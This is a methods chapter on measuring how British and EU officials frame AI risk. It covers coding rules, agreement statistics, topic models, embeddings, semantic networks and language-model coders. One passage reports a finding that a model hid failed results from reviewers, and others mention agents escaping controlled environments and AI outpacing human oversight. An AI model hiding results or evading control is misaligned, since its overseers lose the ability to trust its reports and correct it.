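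When a passage fits two frames, coders should label it by the danger that its remedy is meant to prevent. If there are several remedies or none, they should use the danger that takes up the most words, or the one that comes first if there is a tie. They should also record the other frame as secondary, so the researcher can recalculate the shares with the primary and secondary labels swapped and check whether the finding still holds.

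Passages about biological weapons are the hardest to code, because a terrorist who used AI to start a pandemic would be both misusing it and causing a catastrophe. This codebook assigns these passages to security and misuse because a person intends the harm. Sorting them by scale, and so assigning them to catastrophe, would also be defensible. British ministers have talked about such weapons often enough for the choice to affect the results.

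### Coding blind and testing agreement

Coders who know where a text comes from may expect to find catastrophe in British texts and rights in EU ones. Researchers should therefore mix the passages from both sides and all years in random order, and replace revealing names, so that "the AI Act" becomes "the statute" and "the Manchester Compact" becomes "the agreement". Some passages will still be recognisable, so researchers should also test the blinding by asking coders to guess the origin of each passage. If coders are right much more than half the time, their expectations may still be affecting their coding.

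Before discussing any disagreements, the coders check how often their labels match. Suppose two coders label 100 passages, each marks 30 as catastrophic, and they agree on 86 of the 100. Their decisions must then break down as follows.

| | Coder B: catastrophe | Coder B: another frame | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: catastrophe | 23 | 7 | 30 |
| Coder A: another frame | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

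Some of the 86 per cent agreement would occur by chance. If each coder marked 30 per cent of the passages as catastrophic at random, both would mark a given passage with probability 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09, and neither would mark it with probability 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49. They would therefore be expected to agree on 58 per cent of passages.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how much of the possible improvement on chance the coders achieved:

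κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa here is (0.86 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.28 ÷ 0.42, or 0.67. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Conventions differ on how high it should be. Klaus Krippendorff, a leading authority on content analysis, recommends at least 0.80 for a similar coefficient and drawing only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.80. The kappa in this example would barely support tentative conclusions. The coders agreed on only 23 of the 37 passages that at least one of them thought catastrophic.

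Kappa can also be used to detect poor agreement on rare frames. Suppose two coders each mark 5 of 100 passages as catastrophic, but only 2 of those passages are the same. Their raw agreement is 94 per cent, but they would be expected to agree on 90.5 per cent by chance, so kappa is just 0.37. This is likely to happen with economic strategies, in which officials seldom mention catastrophe.

Researchers should calculate kappa separately for British and EU texts, because a codebook can have a good overall kappa even if it works well for British speeches and badly for the Commission's legal prose. If kappa is too low, they should clarify the definitions and test them on new passages, because coders will remember the old ones. A codebook with a high kappa can still be invalid, since two coders can agree perfectly on a rule that misclassifies passages about biological weapons.

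After the test, the coders settle their disagreements and the researcher calculates the shares. It also helps to calculate the shares from each coder's original labels. In the example, both coders get a share of 0.30 although they disagree about 14 passages. If the gap between the governments narrows under one coder's labels and widens under the other's, the researcher should report the change as unresolved.

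### Counting strategies that contain a theme

In the largest recent study in this field, *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) used a simpler method. They searched for strategies from 205 countries and territories and coded 74 national documents published between 2017 and 2025, along with three regional ones from the EU (the *AI Continent Action Plan*), the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries. They read the strategies to build a codebook of goals, approaches and principles. Then they read them again, copied the words that supported each code into a spreadsheet and recorded the code as present (1) or absent (0).

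Support for national AI research appeared in 71 of the 74 national strategies, and ethical use of AI appeared in 68. Building capacity was a goal in 61, and becoming an AI leader was a goal in 59. Only 23 included human rights among their goals, and only 15 included national security. The other 51 strategies may still mention human rights, because the codebook has a separate code for rights as a principle of ethical use.

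Faveri and Bhasin interpret the high counts as strong convergence. But a total of 68 out of 74 shows only that most governments included the theme at some point in nine years. If nearly every strategy from 2017 and 2018 already contained it, later strategies could have converged on it only slightly.

Faveri and Bhasin also plotted the number of strategies containing each code by year, but their collection has 18 strategies from 2019 and only 5 from 2025. If half of the 2019 strategies and all of the 2025 ones contained a code, the count would fall from 9 to 5 while the proportion doubled. They acknowledge this problem but decided against percentages because a year with three strategies could easily produce 0 or 100 per cent. Different countries also published in different years, so a change may reflect which countries published rather than a change in any country's views. Comparing successive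 strategies from the same governments would avoid this, but few governments have published enough of them.

A low count for a goal does not necessarily mean that the strategies diverge. As with Holzinger's environmental policies, the result depends on how one treats pairs of strategies that both lack the goal. If these pairs count as matches, 67 per cent of all possible pairs match on national security, which few strategies mention, and 57 per cent match on human rights. If one excludes them, the order reverses, with 11 per cent of the remaining pairs matching on national security and 18 per cent on human rights.

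Presence codes also don't measure emphasis. A strategy with one sentence on discrimination scores 1, and so does a strategy with a whole chapter on it. Two governments could therefore diverge widely while both score 1 every year, if one expands its chapter and the other cuts its discussion to a sentence. Passage shares would show this change. But presence codes are quick to apply to long documents, and the copied text lets other researchers check each decision.

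The choice of codes is the greater limitation for studying risk framing. Faveri and Bhasin's codebook includes safety, security and ethical risks but has no code for catastrophe or loss of control, so their results cannot show whether governments converged on those fears. They also do not report a measure of agreement between coders.

### Grading how far two governments agree

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared how the two countries understood each risk instead of whether they mentioned it. They read 30 Chinese and 14 American government and company documents in the original languages and extracted 430 quotations. They graded the overlap on each risk as "strong" if most or all of the material showed the two countries understanding it in the same way, "moderate" if there was some overlap with important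 differences, and "weak" if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

The overlap was strong on two risks, poor reliability and a lack of transparency towards users. It was moderate on five others, including discrimination, weak cybersecurity and dangerous capabilities. On privacy, the overlap was weak.

A presence code, which records only whether a document mentions a topic, would miss a difference in how American and Chinese documents treat dangerous capabilities. Both mention chemical hazards, so both would be coded 1. President Biden's executive order on AI was about whether AI would help people develop weapons. A Chinese state-linked research institute was worried about what a model might output, and listed hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography.

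The grades have weaknesses too. Siddiqui and colleagues had two authors judge each case independently and resolve disagreements through discussion, but they did not calculate a formal measure of agreement. Their American evidence relied heavily on Biden's order, which the United States rescinded after they finished their analysis. They graded the overlap only once, in spring 2024, so their results show similarity at that time but not convergence. To measure change, someone would have to repeat the grading with the same criteria, ideally without knowing the earlier grades.

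A comparison of Britain and the EU could use both shares, to measure how much attention each gives to loss of control, and a grade, to judge whether they mean the same thing by it.

### The speeches of 2023 and 2026

This codebook reading of the British and EU texts is illustrative, and no second coder has tested it. It is mainly useful for showing which passages and coding rules determine the result.

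The British and EU speeches of 2023 are more alike than the leaders' reputations would suggest. Both leaders quoted a statement by hundreds of AI scientists and executives that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Both speeches would therefore score 1 on any code that records only whether a speech mentions catastrophe.

Sunak first warned that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build, help terrorists spread fear, and help criminals commit fraud, cyber attacks and child sexual abuse. He then turned to humanity losing control of AI, which he described as the most unlikely and extreme case and not something people should lose sleep over. Under this codebook, security and misuse is his leading frame and loss of control is second.

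The main danger von der Leyen named in her short section on AI was extinction. Most of the rest was about remedies: guardrails, an international panel of experts like the one on climate change, and support for innovation. Her call for "human-centric" AI is too general to count as a passage about rights. Catastrophe is therefore her leading frame, and it probably makes up a larger share of her risk passages than of Sunak's. But she has very few risk passages, and Sunak said far more about catastrophe in total. Researchers should print the number of passages beside each share so that readers can see when a high figure depends on a single quotation.

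In 2026 Burnham put loss of control first. The statement the Prime Minister's Office published has 16 passages, not counting the headline and opening summary, which repeat later text.

| Category | Passages | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe and loss of control | 5 | Two calls for humans to retain control, two warnings of a tipping point, and the four guardrails |
| Security and misuse | 1 | An attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that AI tools appeared to have enabled |
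| Unspecified risk | 4 | "Huge risks", "growing risks", "AI safety" and concern about the pace of progress |
| No danger from AI | 6 | Two passages on standards and evaluation, and four on cyber security |

Five of the six passages that specify a danger concern loss of control, a share of 0.83. The passage on the guardrails is the difficult one to code because it starts with making sure that AI does what people want and that they can step in, but ends with keeping AI away from "bad actors". Under the tie rule, it counts as loss of control because oversight takes up more of the text. If it were coded as misuse instead, the share would fall to 0.67.

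The four passages on cyber security matter more. They cover a bill, an amendment to it, government spending and a national plan, and they follow directly from the attack on the department. The codebook excludes them because none presents AI as a cause of harm. A coder who treated them as part of the response to AI-enabled attacks would count five passages on security and five on loss of control, and the share would drop to 0.50. This exclusion rule therefore determines whether Burnham's statement is coded as overwhelmingly about loss of control or as evenly balanced, yet readers of the final percentage would probably never see the rule.

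The best comparison of the leaders' own framing would use von der Leyen's full speech and a transcript of what Burnham told the committee. The British statement is a news release, so the European Commission's summary of von der Leyen's address is closer to it in format, but the summary names no specific danger, so there is no share to calculate. Its section on AI has a quotation about "possibilities and risks", a plan to discuss pacing the frontier with leading AI companies, a promise to work with partners on model evaluation and early warning, and some industrial initiatives. In the full speech, von der Leyen warned about self-improving models and about agents escaping from controlled environments, both of which belong under loss of control. Her officials left these warnings out of the summary, while Burnham's officials put his in the headline, which is a real difference in how the two governments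 publicise AI risks.

Burnham also published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). In the extracts that Faisal (2026) quotes in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, the directors wrote that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a model will do what its developers want, and warned that AI systems could take over more of AI development while people become less able to monitor them. Loss of control is clearly the leading frame.

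One of their findings is harder to classify. According to Faisal, the institute found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hiding failed results from reviewers and missing known safety violations in some of the transcripts it checked. Missing violations could be an ordinary product fault, while hiding results from reviewers undermines human oversight. A coder would assign the passage to loss of control and record product safety as a secondary category.

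The letter should be coded separately from Burnham's statement because it is technical advice, unlike the Commission's speech. Burnham also repeated part of it to the committee. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes him citing the institute's belief that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Pooling the letter with his testimony would count that claim twice. Coded separately, the letter is useful evidence of where his framing came from.

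Certainty can also change between adviser and politician. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that they "remain highly uncertain". Burnham told the committee that the institute was not certain, but his published quotation said that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point". Sunak had called loss of control the most unlikely case. A share does not measure this change, so coders could also grade each danger as remote, possible or approaching. On that scale, British rhetoric has moved from remote to approaching since 2023, even though both prime ministers talked about losing control.

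Whether the speeches converged depends on how one classifies weapons of mass destruction. Under this codebook, Britain's leading frame changed from misuse to loss of control, while the EU's was catastrophe or loss of control in both years, so Britain appears to have moved towards the EU. If weapons of mass destruction instead count as catastrophe, that frame may lead in Sunak's speech too, and the leading frames would then match in both years. Under either rule, both sides talked about humans losing control or about extinction in 2023 and 2026, and Burnham gave the danger more prominence than Sunak had.

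### The strategies of 2025

Both strategies frame AI risk mainly as economic loss. The British *AI Opportunities Action Plan* consists of 50 recommendations by Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who advised the government. He warned that Britain risked falling behind the United States and China, and wanted it to make AI and not merely use it. The EU's *AI Continent Action Plan*, a Commission document about computing power, data, skills, adoption and simpler rules, notes that Europe has less data-centre capacity than the United States and China and relies heavily on foreign-controlled infrastructure. Economic loss counts as the dominant framing because the main proposals in both plans respond to these concerns.

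The secondary themes differ. Clifford recommended that the government keep supporting the AI Safety Institute's research, and he treated good regulation partly as a way to encourage adoption. The Commission presented the AI Act as a source of trust and promised to help companies comply with it. Both documents contain little about catastrophe, so one or two passages would determine whether that frame's share was unusually high or low.

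The documents also differ in authority. Clifford wrote as an adviser, and his views became policy only when ministers responded. The government published its response on the same day and broadly accepted the recommendations. Before counting a passage as British framing, coders should therefore check the response to make sure ministers did not reject it.

Faveri and Bhasin's codes for becoming a leader and remaining competitive would capture much of this material, but as ambitions rather than fears. A government can want to lead without presenting second place as dangerous, so coders using the five frames should count a passage only if its author describes a loss.

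| Texts | Britain's leading frame | The EU's leading frame |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches, 2023 | Security and misuse: weapons, terrorism and crime | Catastrophe: the statement on extinction |
| Strategies, 2025 | Economic loss: falling behind the United States and China | Economic loss: too little computing capacity and too much dependence |
| Statements, 2026 | Loss of control: self-improving AI and the tipping point | Loss of control: self-improving models and escaping agents |

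The 2025 row of the table contains a different kind of document, so the table doesn't show that both governments stopped considering catastrophic risks in 2025 and resumed a year later. Measuring change in strategies would require an earlier pair, such as Britain's *National AI Strategy* and the EU's revised *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, both from 2021. However, von der Leyen's speeches do suggest some change. Soares and Jahangir considered her remark about not needing to develop frontier technology a major shift from her 2025 address.

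### Texts that both sides signed

Joint declarations need separate treatment because the wording is identical for every signatory. Suppose 40 of 100 British risk passages and 20 of 100 EU ones are about catastrophe, a gap of 0.20. If a researcher adds to both sides a joint declaration with 20 risk passages, 10 of them about catastrophe, the shares become 0.42 and 0.25, and the gap shrinks to 0.17, although neither government has changed its own documents. Siddiqui and colleagues left international declarations out of their collection because they wanted to know how each country described AI to its own public.

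In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, Britain, the EU and the other signatories expressed concern about human rights, privacy and fairness as well as catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control. Governments worried mainly about discrimination and governments worried mainly about biological weapons could both sign it. Such breadth makes agreement easier to reach but less informative about whether governments frame AI risk in the same way.

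China and the United States also signed the declaration, so their domestic documents offer a rough test of what a signature means. Siddiqui and colleagues collected documents from both countries five months later and found weak overlap on privacy. They found some Chinese concern about AI evading human control, but much more discussion of it in the United States. The comparison shows that two governments can sign the same list of dangers while their domestic documents give those dangers very different weight. It cannot show that signing had no effect, because many of the documents were older than the declaration.

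At the Paris summit in February 2025, the EU signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but Britain and the United States declined. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. This explanation is better evidence of framing than the missing signature, because it shows which danger British officials thought the others had neglected. But it is a public justification, and a government may have diplomatic reasons for refusing that it prefers not to give.

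A year later, Britain and the EU both endorsed the Delhi AI summit's declaration, which was mainly about spreading AI's benefits and relied on voluntary commitments. Their positions on summit declarations therefore matched in 2023, differed in 2025 and matched again in 2026, but the subject changed each time, from frontier risks to inclusion and sustainability to wider access. This pattern reflects what the host countries proposed as much as whether British and EU fears were growing alike.

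A shared signature proves that both governments accepted a text on a certain date, but not that they consider the dangers in it equally important or will still do so after a change of leader. A stronger test is whether the agreed language later appears in documents that each government writes for its own public. If British and EU officials both seldom mentioned loss of control before Bletchley but did so regularly afterwards, the declaration might have helped to spread the idea. Von der Leyen quoted the warning about extinction seven weeks before the summit, so the EU, at least, was already using some of that language.

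## Comparing policy texts by computer

To test whether the language of the Bletchley Declaration spread into domestic documents, researchers would have to read thousands of pages from each government. That is too much for two coders, but software can search, sort or label the pages within hours. There are five main ways of doing this, listed here from simplest to most complex.

| Method | What goes in | What the software computes | What comes out | What it misses |
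|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word lists | Texts and chosen words | Counts, sometimes weighted | Word frequencies and a similarity score | Context, negation and synonyms |
| Topic models | Passages, often with a number of topics | Groups of words or passages that go together | Each text's share of each topic | Whether a text treats the topic as a danger |
| Sentence embeddings | Passages | A long list of numbers for each passage | Similarity between any two passages | Why the passages are similar |
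| Semantic networks | Texts and a window size | Pairs of words that occur together more than chance predicts | A map of linked terms | What the text asserts about the link |
| Language models as coders | Passages and a codebook | The most suitable label | A label for each passage | Errors that vary with the prompt, model or type of text |

With all five, a difference between kinds of document can look like a difference between governments, because speeches, strategies and statutes use different vocabulary even when the same government writes them.

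### Word lists and cosine similarity

A researcher can track the catastrophe frame by counting words from a list that stands for it, such as "catastrophic" and "extinction". Anyone can repeat the count and get the same answer. But a sentence dismissing extinction counts as much as one warning of it, and Burnham's "tipping point" doesn't count unless the list includes that phrase.

Researchers can also compare whole texts by treating each text's counts as a vector, or ordered list of numbers. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

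cos(A, B) = Σ aᵢbᵢ ÷ (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the counts of word i in the two texts. The result is 1 if the texts use the words in the same proportions and 0 if they share none of them. Length makes no difference, since doubling every count in one text leaves the result unchanged.

Suppose "risk", "rights" and "catastrophic" occur 10, 2 and 8 times in one text and 10, 8 and 2 times in another. The cosine similarity of the texts is 132 ÷ 168, or .79, which looks high for two texts with opposite priorities. Without "risk", it falls to 32 ÷ 68, or .47. Almost every AI policy contains the word "risk", so its presence in both texts is weak evidence that their framings are similar, yet it accounts for most of the .79.

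A common remedy is a weighting called TF-IDF, which multiplies each word's count by log(N/n), where N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. If all 50 documents contain "risk", its weight is log(1), or 0. If 25 contain "rights" and 10 contain "catastrophic", the similarity in the example becomes .59. This result depends on the other 48 documents, so adding statutes to the collection could change the score for two speeches. Researchers should therefore calculate the weights once, from a fixed collection covering all the years.

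TF-IDF can also suggest which words to put on a list. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) applied it to 91 laws, bills and other policies. The words "export", "control" and "country" distinguished policies on national security, while "individual", "consumer" and "employment" distinguished those on civil and human rights. If applied to British and EU texts, TF-IDF would probably pick out "Member State" and "Secretary of State" first, which distinguish the governments but have nothing to do with risk.

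### Topic models

A topic model needs no word list. The best-known kind, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words with different probabilities. The researcher chooses the number of topics, and the software looks for the mixtures that best account for the words in the documents. It produces a list of typical words for each topic, which the researcher must interpret and name. It also calculates each topic's share of each document. *The state’s role in governing artificial intelligence* combined LDA with reading by hand to study 31 national strategies.

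Structural topic models add information about each document, such as its author and date. *Strategically Constructed Narratives on Artificial Intelligence* used one on the AI policies of 33 countries and found six common narratives, whose prominence varied between countries and over time. For Britain and the EU, a researcher could estimate how a topic's share depends on both:

share = a + b(EU) + c(year) + d(EU × year)

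"EU" is 1 for EU documents and 0 for British ones, and "year" is the number of years since the start. b is the initial gap, and d is its change per year. If b is −0.20 and d is 0.05, EU documents start 20 percentage points below British ones, and the gap narrows by 5 points a year. The researcher can add a term for genre if both governments have documents in each genre.

A newer method, BERTopic, first converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then groups passages with similar embeddings and describes each group by its most distinctive words. It can put "loss of control" and "systems that escape oversight" in the same topic even though they share no words.

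In *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025), Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues compared LDA and BERTopic with hand coding and judged BERTopic more accurate and easier to interpret. They then split eight EU documents into sentences and obtained 227 clusters, about 14 per cent of which were too incoherent to interpret. They concluded that EU discourse had shifted after the AI Act from ethical aspirations towards enforcement and compliance.

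However, all four earlier documents came from an expert group that wrote voluntary guidelines and recommendations. The later four were the Act, two sets of Commission guidelines on it and a code of practice. Even if EU policymakers' views on AI had stayed the same, the themes could have changed in this way because advisers write about ethics, while statutes set out duties.

Kajava, Öhman and colleagues (2025), in *Post-GPT Policy*, studied how the discussion of risk in EU policy documents and media articles changed after the release of ChatGPT and the introduction of the AI Act. They combined close reading with guided BERTopic, in which researchers supply seed words to steer the topics. The discussion emphasised cybersecurity, unequal access to computing resources between regions, education and AI literacy, and the implications of risks occurring at scale.

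These emphases only partly fit the five-frame codebook. Cybersecurity belongs mostly under security and misuse, and a shortage of computing power under economic loss. But AI literacy is a remedy, and scale doesn't belong to any one frame because almost any danger can occur at scale. Topics also lack the cause, judgement and remedy that make up a frame, so someone still has to read the passages in each topic to identify the frames. Kajava and colleagues studied only the EU, so their results could be one half of a comparison with Britain. The British half would need to use the same seed words and keep newspapers separate from government documents.

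*When Politicians Talk AI* avoids much of the difficulty with genre by comparing parliamentary debates in the United States, the EU, Singapore and Switzerland. Discussion of AI surged in all four after ChatGPT's release, mainly because of concerns about ethics and regulation. American politicians emphasised defence, while those in the European Parliament emphasised ethical governance. Genre is unlikely to explain that difference, since all the texts are debates. Debates in the House of Commons would be an obvious addition.

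The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two complete sets of topic shares. If P and Q are the shares and M is their average, then:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P ÷ M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q ÷ M)

With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between two texts' topic shares is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the texts have no topic in common. Suppose one government devotes 50 per cent of its text to risk in general, 10 per cent to rights and 40 per cent to catastrophe, and another devotes 50, 40 and 10 per cent to the same topics. The divergence is 0.14. If the researcher leaves out the general topic and rescales the other two to 20 and 80 per cent for the first government and 80 and 20 per cent for the second, the divergence doubles to 0.28. As with cosine similarity, shared material makes a difference in priorities look smaller. The divergence also does not show which government moved,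 so researchers should report the topic shares beside it.

### Sentence embeddings and the effect of genre

Researchers can also compare embeddings directly, using cosine similarity. Developers train embedding models to give similar numbers to passages with similar meanings, so two passages can score highly without sharing any words.

However, unrelated texts do not necessarily have a similarity score of zero. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) explains that unrelated items can seem close because all the vectors point in roughly the same direction. A score of .80 between a British and an EU speech therefore means little until the researcher knows how high unrelated speeches score.

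Carvão and colleagues had a related problem. They cut their 91 policies into 200-word chunks and compared each chunk with definitions of 31 kinds of provision, such as incident reporting. Most scores fell between 40 and 65 on a scale from 0 to 100. They attributed this partly to real overlap between policies and partly to the geometry of embeddings. The 20 policies they had chosen as examples of safety and security scored slightly higher on national security (54.7) than on safety and security (53.3).

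Carvão and colleagues warn that their scores measure whether a subject is present in a text, not whether the text promotes, restricts or exempts it. The AI Act, for example, scored 53 on national security, although it exempts AI systems used exclusively for that purpose. Such scores could not show whether British policy moved from safety towards national security when the AI Safety Institute changed its name.

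Embeddings also contain information about genre and source. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) mixed American bill summaries, executive orders and newspaper articles on 21 policy subjects, then sorted them into 21 clusters. They measured success by purity, the proportion of texts that belong to the main subject of their cluster. With MiniLM, a small embedding model, purity was only .27 because a text's source influenced its cluster. When they removed the information that a linear formula could use to predict the source, purity rose to .41.

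Correcting for genre works only if genre and government vary separately. If all the EU texts are statutes and all the British ones are speeches, removing the effect of genre also removes the difference between the governments. A researcher with speeches and strategies from both can remove the effect of genre and still compare the governments.

Corrected embeddings may still contain information about the source. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (Kiepura, Ash and colleagues, 2026) tested corrections that don't need source labels. The corrections made the embeddings more useful, but a more flexible classifier could sometimes still identify the source when a linear one did little better than chance. Researchers should test corrected embeddings with both kinds of classifier.

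The number of passages matters too if researchers average each government's embeddings. Green, Hobbs and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Distances in High Dimensional Spaces*, show that uncertainty about such averages can considerably bias the distance between them. Random error moves each average in its own direction, so the two tend to look further apart than they are. For squared Euclidean distance (the sum of the squared differences between the two lists) and independent passages, the expected excess is:

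V₁ ÷ n₁ + V₂ ÷ n₂

If the total variance of each government's embeddings is 1 and there is no real difference between the two governments, the expected distance between them is 0.10 with 20 passages each and 0.01 with 200. If a collection grew from 20 passages per government in 2023 to 200 in 2026, the distance would seem to shrink by 90 per cent even though neither government had changed what it wrote. Green and colleagues offer a correction, and drawing the same number of passages in every year also helps.

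### Semantic networks and the meaning of "safety"

The methods described so far all treat shared language as a sign of similarity. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, argue that shared language can be misleading, because the EU, the United States and China use the same words to govern different things. They support this with a semantic network for each jurisdiction.

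They collected official texts from 2023 to 2025, including the AI Act, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They turned set phrases such as "conformity assessment" into single units, or tokens, and moved a window 15 tokens wide through the texts. Two terms co-occur when they fall in the same window. Normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI) measures whether this happens more often than chance would predict:

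NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) ÷ (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ [−log₂ P(x, y)]

P(x) is the proportion of windows that contain x, and P(x, y) is the proportion that contain both x and y. The result is 1 if the terms always occur together, 0 if they co-occur as often as expected by chance, and −1 if they never do. Guo and Zhang removed links with low scores but kept some links to basic terms such as "AI" and "safety" because of their raw counts.

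Guo and Zhang then calculated how central each term was. A term's degree centrality is the proportion of other terms it is linked to. Eigenvector centrality is higher for terms linked to other well-connected terms, and they used it to identify the mechanisms by which each jurisdiction governs AI.

| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest degree centrality | High risk (0.367) | Risk (0.388) | *Anquan*, meaning safety or security (0.286) |
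| Highest eigenvector centrality | Conformity assessment (0.455), notified body (0.451), quality management (0.451) | Education (0.437), employment (0.401), finance (0.401) | Generation and synthesis (0.484), identifiers (0.460), content (0.421) |
| Closest to "safety" by NPMI | Health (0.517), security (0.319) | Robustness (0.383), reliability (0.342) | Stability (0.242), evaluation (0.226) |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU governs AI as a product to certify, the United States governs it as a system to optimise, and China governs it as infrastructure to keep stable. They call this "structural incommensurability" and argue that governments can agree on principles without their rules becoming compatible. If they are right, counting how often Britain and the EU mention "safety" would reveal little about convergence.

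But the counts behind the scores are small. A token that occurs once normally falls in 15 windows, one for each position it can take. "Robustness", the word most closely associated with "safety" in the American texts, appears in 15 windows, so the association comes from a single use. The second closest association, with "reliability", also comes from a single use. In the Chinese texts, "stability" appears in 135 windows, which corresponds to about nine uses.

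The EU result is better supported, since "health" occurs 83 times and 715 of its 975 windows also contain "safety". But the AI Act repeatedly refers to protecting "health, safety and fundamental rights". *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) also uses this wording to describe the Act's purpose. Treating the whole phrase as one token would show how much of the association comes from it.

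The windows probably also covered more text than Guo and Zhang intended when they chose 15 tokens to approximate a complex policy clause. An NPMI of 0.383 for "robustness" is possible only if the American network has about 2,000 windows, and therefore about 2,000 tokens, but Executive Order 14110 alone is nearly 20,000 words long. Most words must have been removed before windowing, so 15 tokens may span a long paragraph of the original text. The Chinese network kept everyday words such as "add" and "accelerate", so its windows probably cover shorter passages.

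Some other scores fit the argument poorly. Guo and Zhang describe *anquan* as a "super-node" that bridges technical and political concerns, but the degree centrality of "safety" is 0.286 in all three networks. Betweenness centrality, which measures how often a term lies on the shortest path between two others, is higher for "safety" in the EU network (0.093) than for *anquan* in the Chinese one (0.051). "Product" is also closer to "safety" in the American texts (0.192) than in the EU ones (0.121), although Guo and Zhang identify the EU as the jurisdiction that treats AI as a product.

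Genre could explain many of the remaining differences. Conformity assessments and notified bodies, which check products before sale, are prominent because the EU collection contains a product-safety statute. The United States had no comparable federal statute, so its collection relies on documents such as the executive order. "Finance" occurs six times in the American texts but has the third-highest eigenvector centrality. A few lists of sectors that name education, employment and finance together would be enough to produce that score.

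One could test this by comparing the networks for the AI Act and the Commission's own strategies. If they differ as much as the EU and American networks do, the type of document is enough to explain the EU-American difference. LSE Business Review's *How countries write their AI futures* gives another reason for doubt. It describes an analysis of national strategies which found that governments combine priorities in more varied ways than the familiar American, European and Chinese models suggest.

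Guo and Zhang included no British texts, so their results do not show whether British and EU texts use "safety" in similar ways. The results also do not show change over time, because each network pools texts from three years. Shared words can still hide different meanings, as Guo and Zhang warn, and hand coders can check for this by reading a sample of British and EU passages that mention "safety".

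### Language models as coders

A large language model can apply a codebook to a passage much as a human coder would. The researcher supplies the definitions, the passage and instructions for labeling it, and the model returns a label. Unlike a word count, the label can depend on whether a speaker is warning of a danger or dismissing it.

In *How Governments Frame Artificial Intelligence*, Zhumadilov uses language models to discover frames as well as count them. Zhumadilov notes that methods for measuring political frames vary and remain contested. The paper therefore goes back to Entman's definition and has the models extract combinations of problem, cause, moral judgement and remedy from strategies published by 86 countries between 2017 and 2026. Each strategy then receives salience scores that show how its emphasis is distributed across the frames, and humans check the results.

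Preliminary results suggest that most strategies combine several frames. Building national capacity is the most common emphasis, while concern about sovereignty and dependence on foreign technology is concentrated among lower-income countries and middle powers. The method keeps together the parts of a frame that a topic model separates. But when frames are derived from the documents being compared, adding documents may change the frames, so a fixed codebook is safer for measuring change between 2023 and 2026.

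How well models agree with people depends on the task. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took classification tasks from 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts from each. Thirteen language models and three doctoral students labelled all the texts using the same codebooks. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as Cohen's kappa.

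In the seven studies where the students agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B, scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. In the other seven, the students' average was 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. The models also tended to disagree more with the students on texts that divided the students. In the first group of studies, the models' raw agreement with a student was about 89 per cent when the other two students agreed with each other and 66 per cent when they did not.

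This is good evidence that recent models can match lightly prepared human coders, but it does not show that either is accurate enough. The students had no training or trial round, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably do better. The students' alpha was only 0.43 on the task most like coding AI risk, identifying texts that treat climate change as a security matter. Each task was also a single yes-or-no question, which is simpler than choosing among five frames.

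Better definitions improved agreement more than a different coder would have. For a study of how officials discuss an adversary's domestic politics, Nakamura and colleagues wrote a clearer codebook with explicit rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models' agreement with the students reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two of the weaker models did worse, perhaps because the instructions were longer.

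Models can disagree widely when the instructions leave more to judgement. Carvão and colleagues used the same prompt to have six commercial models score policies from 0 to 100. For the AI provisions of an American defence act, Gemini 3 Pro gave a national security score of 71.3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 gave 38.75. A researcher who scored the 2023 documents with one of these models and the 2026 documents with the other could mistake the difference between the models for a large change in policy. *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (2025) describes the match between human and machine labels as imperfect, although it cites a study in which GPT-4 labelled political stance and sentiment more consistently than people did.

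### Checks for a British and EU study

As in hand coding, the first safeguard is to match genres within each year. Parliamentary debates are the best source for automated methods because both sides produce many of them in a similar form. The AI Act has no British equivalent, so researchers should leave it out of any collection they use to measure rhetoric.

Researchers should then remove boilerplate, such as contact details, legal citations and the standard paragraphs at the end of press releases. Repeated formulas such as "health, safety and fundamental rights" are harder to handle, because officials chose those words and they carry some meaning. Researchers should calculate the results twice, first counting every occurrence of these formulas and then counting each formula only once per document.

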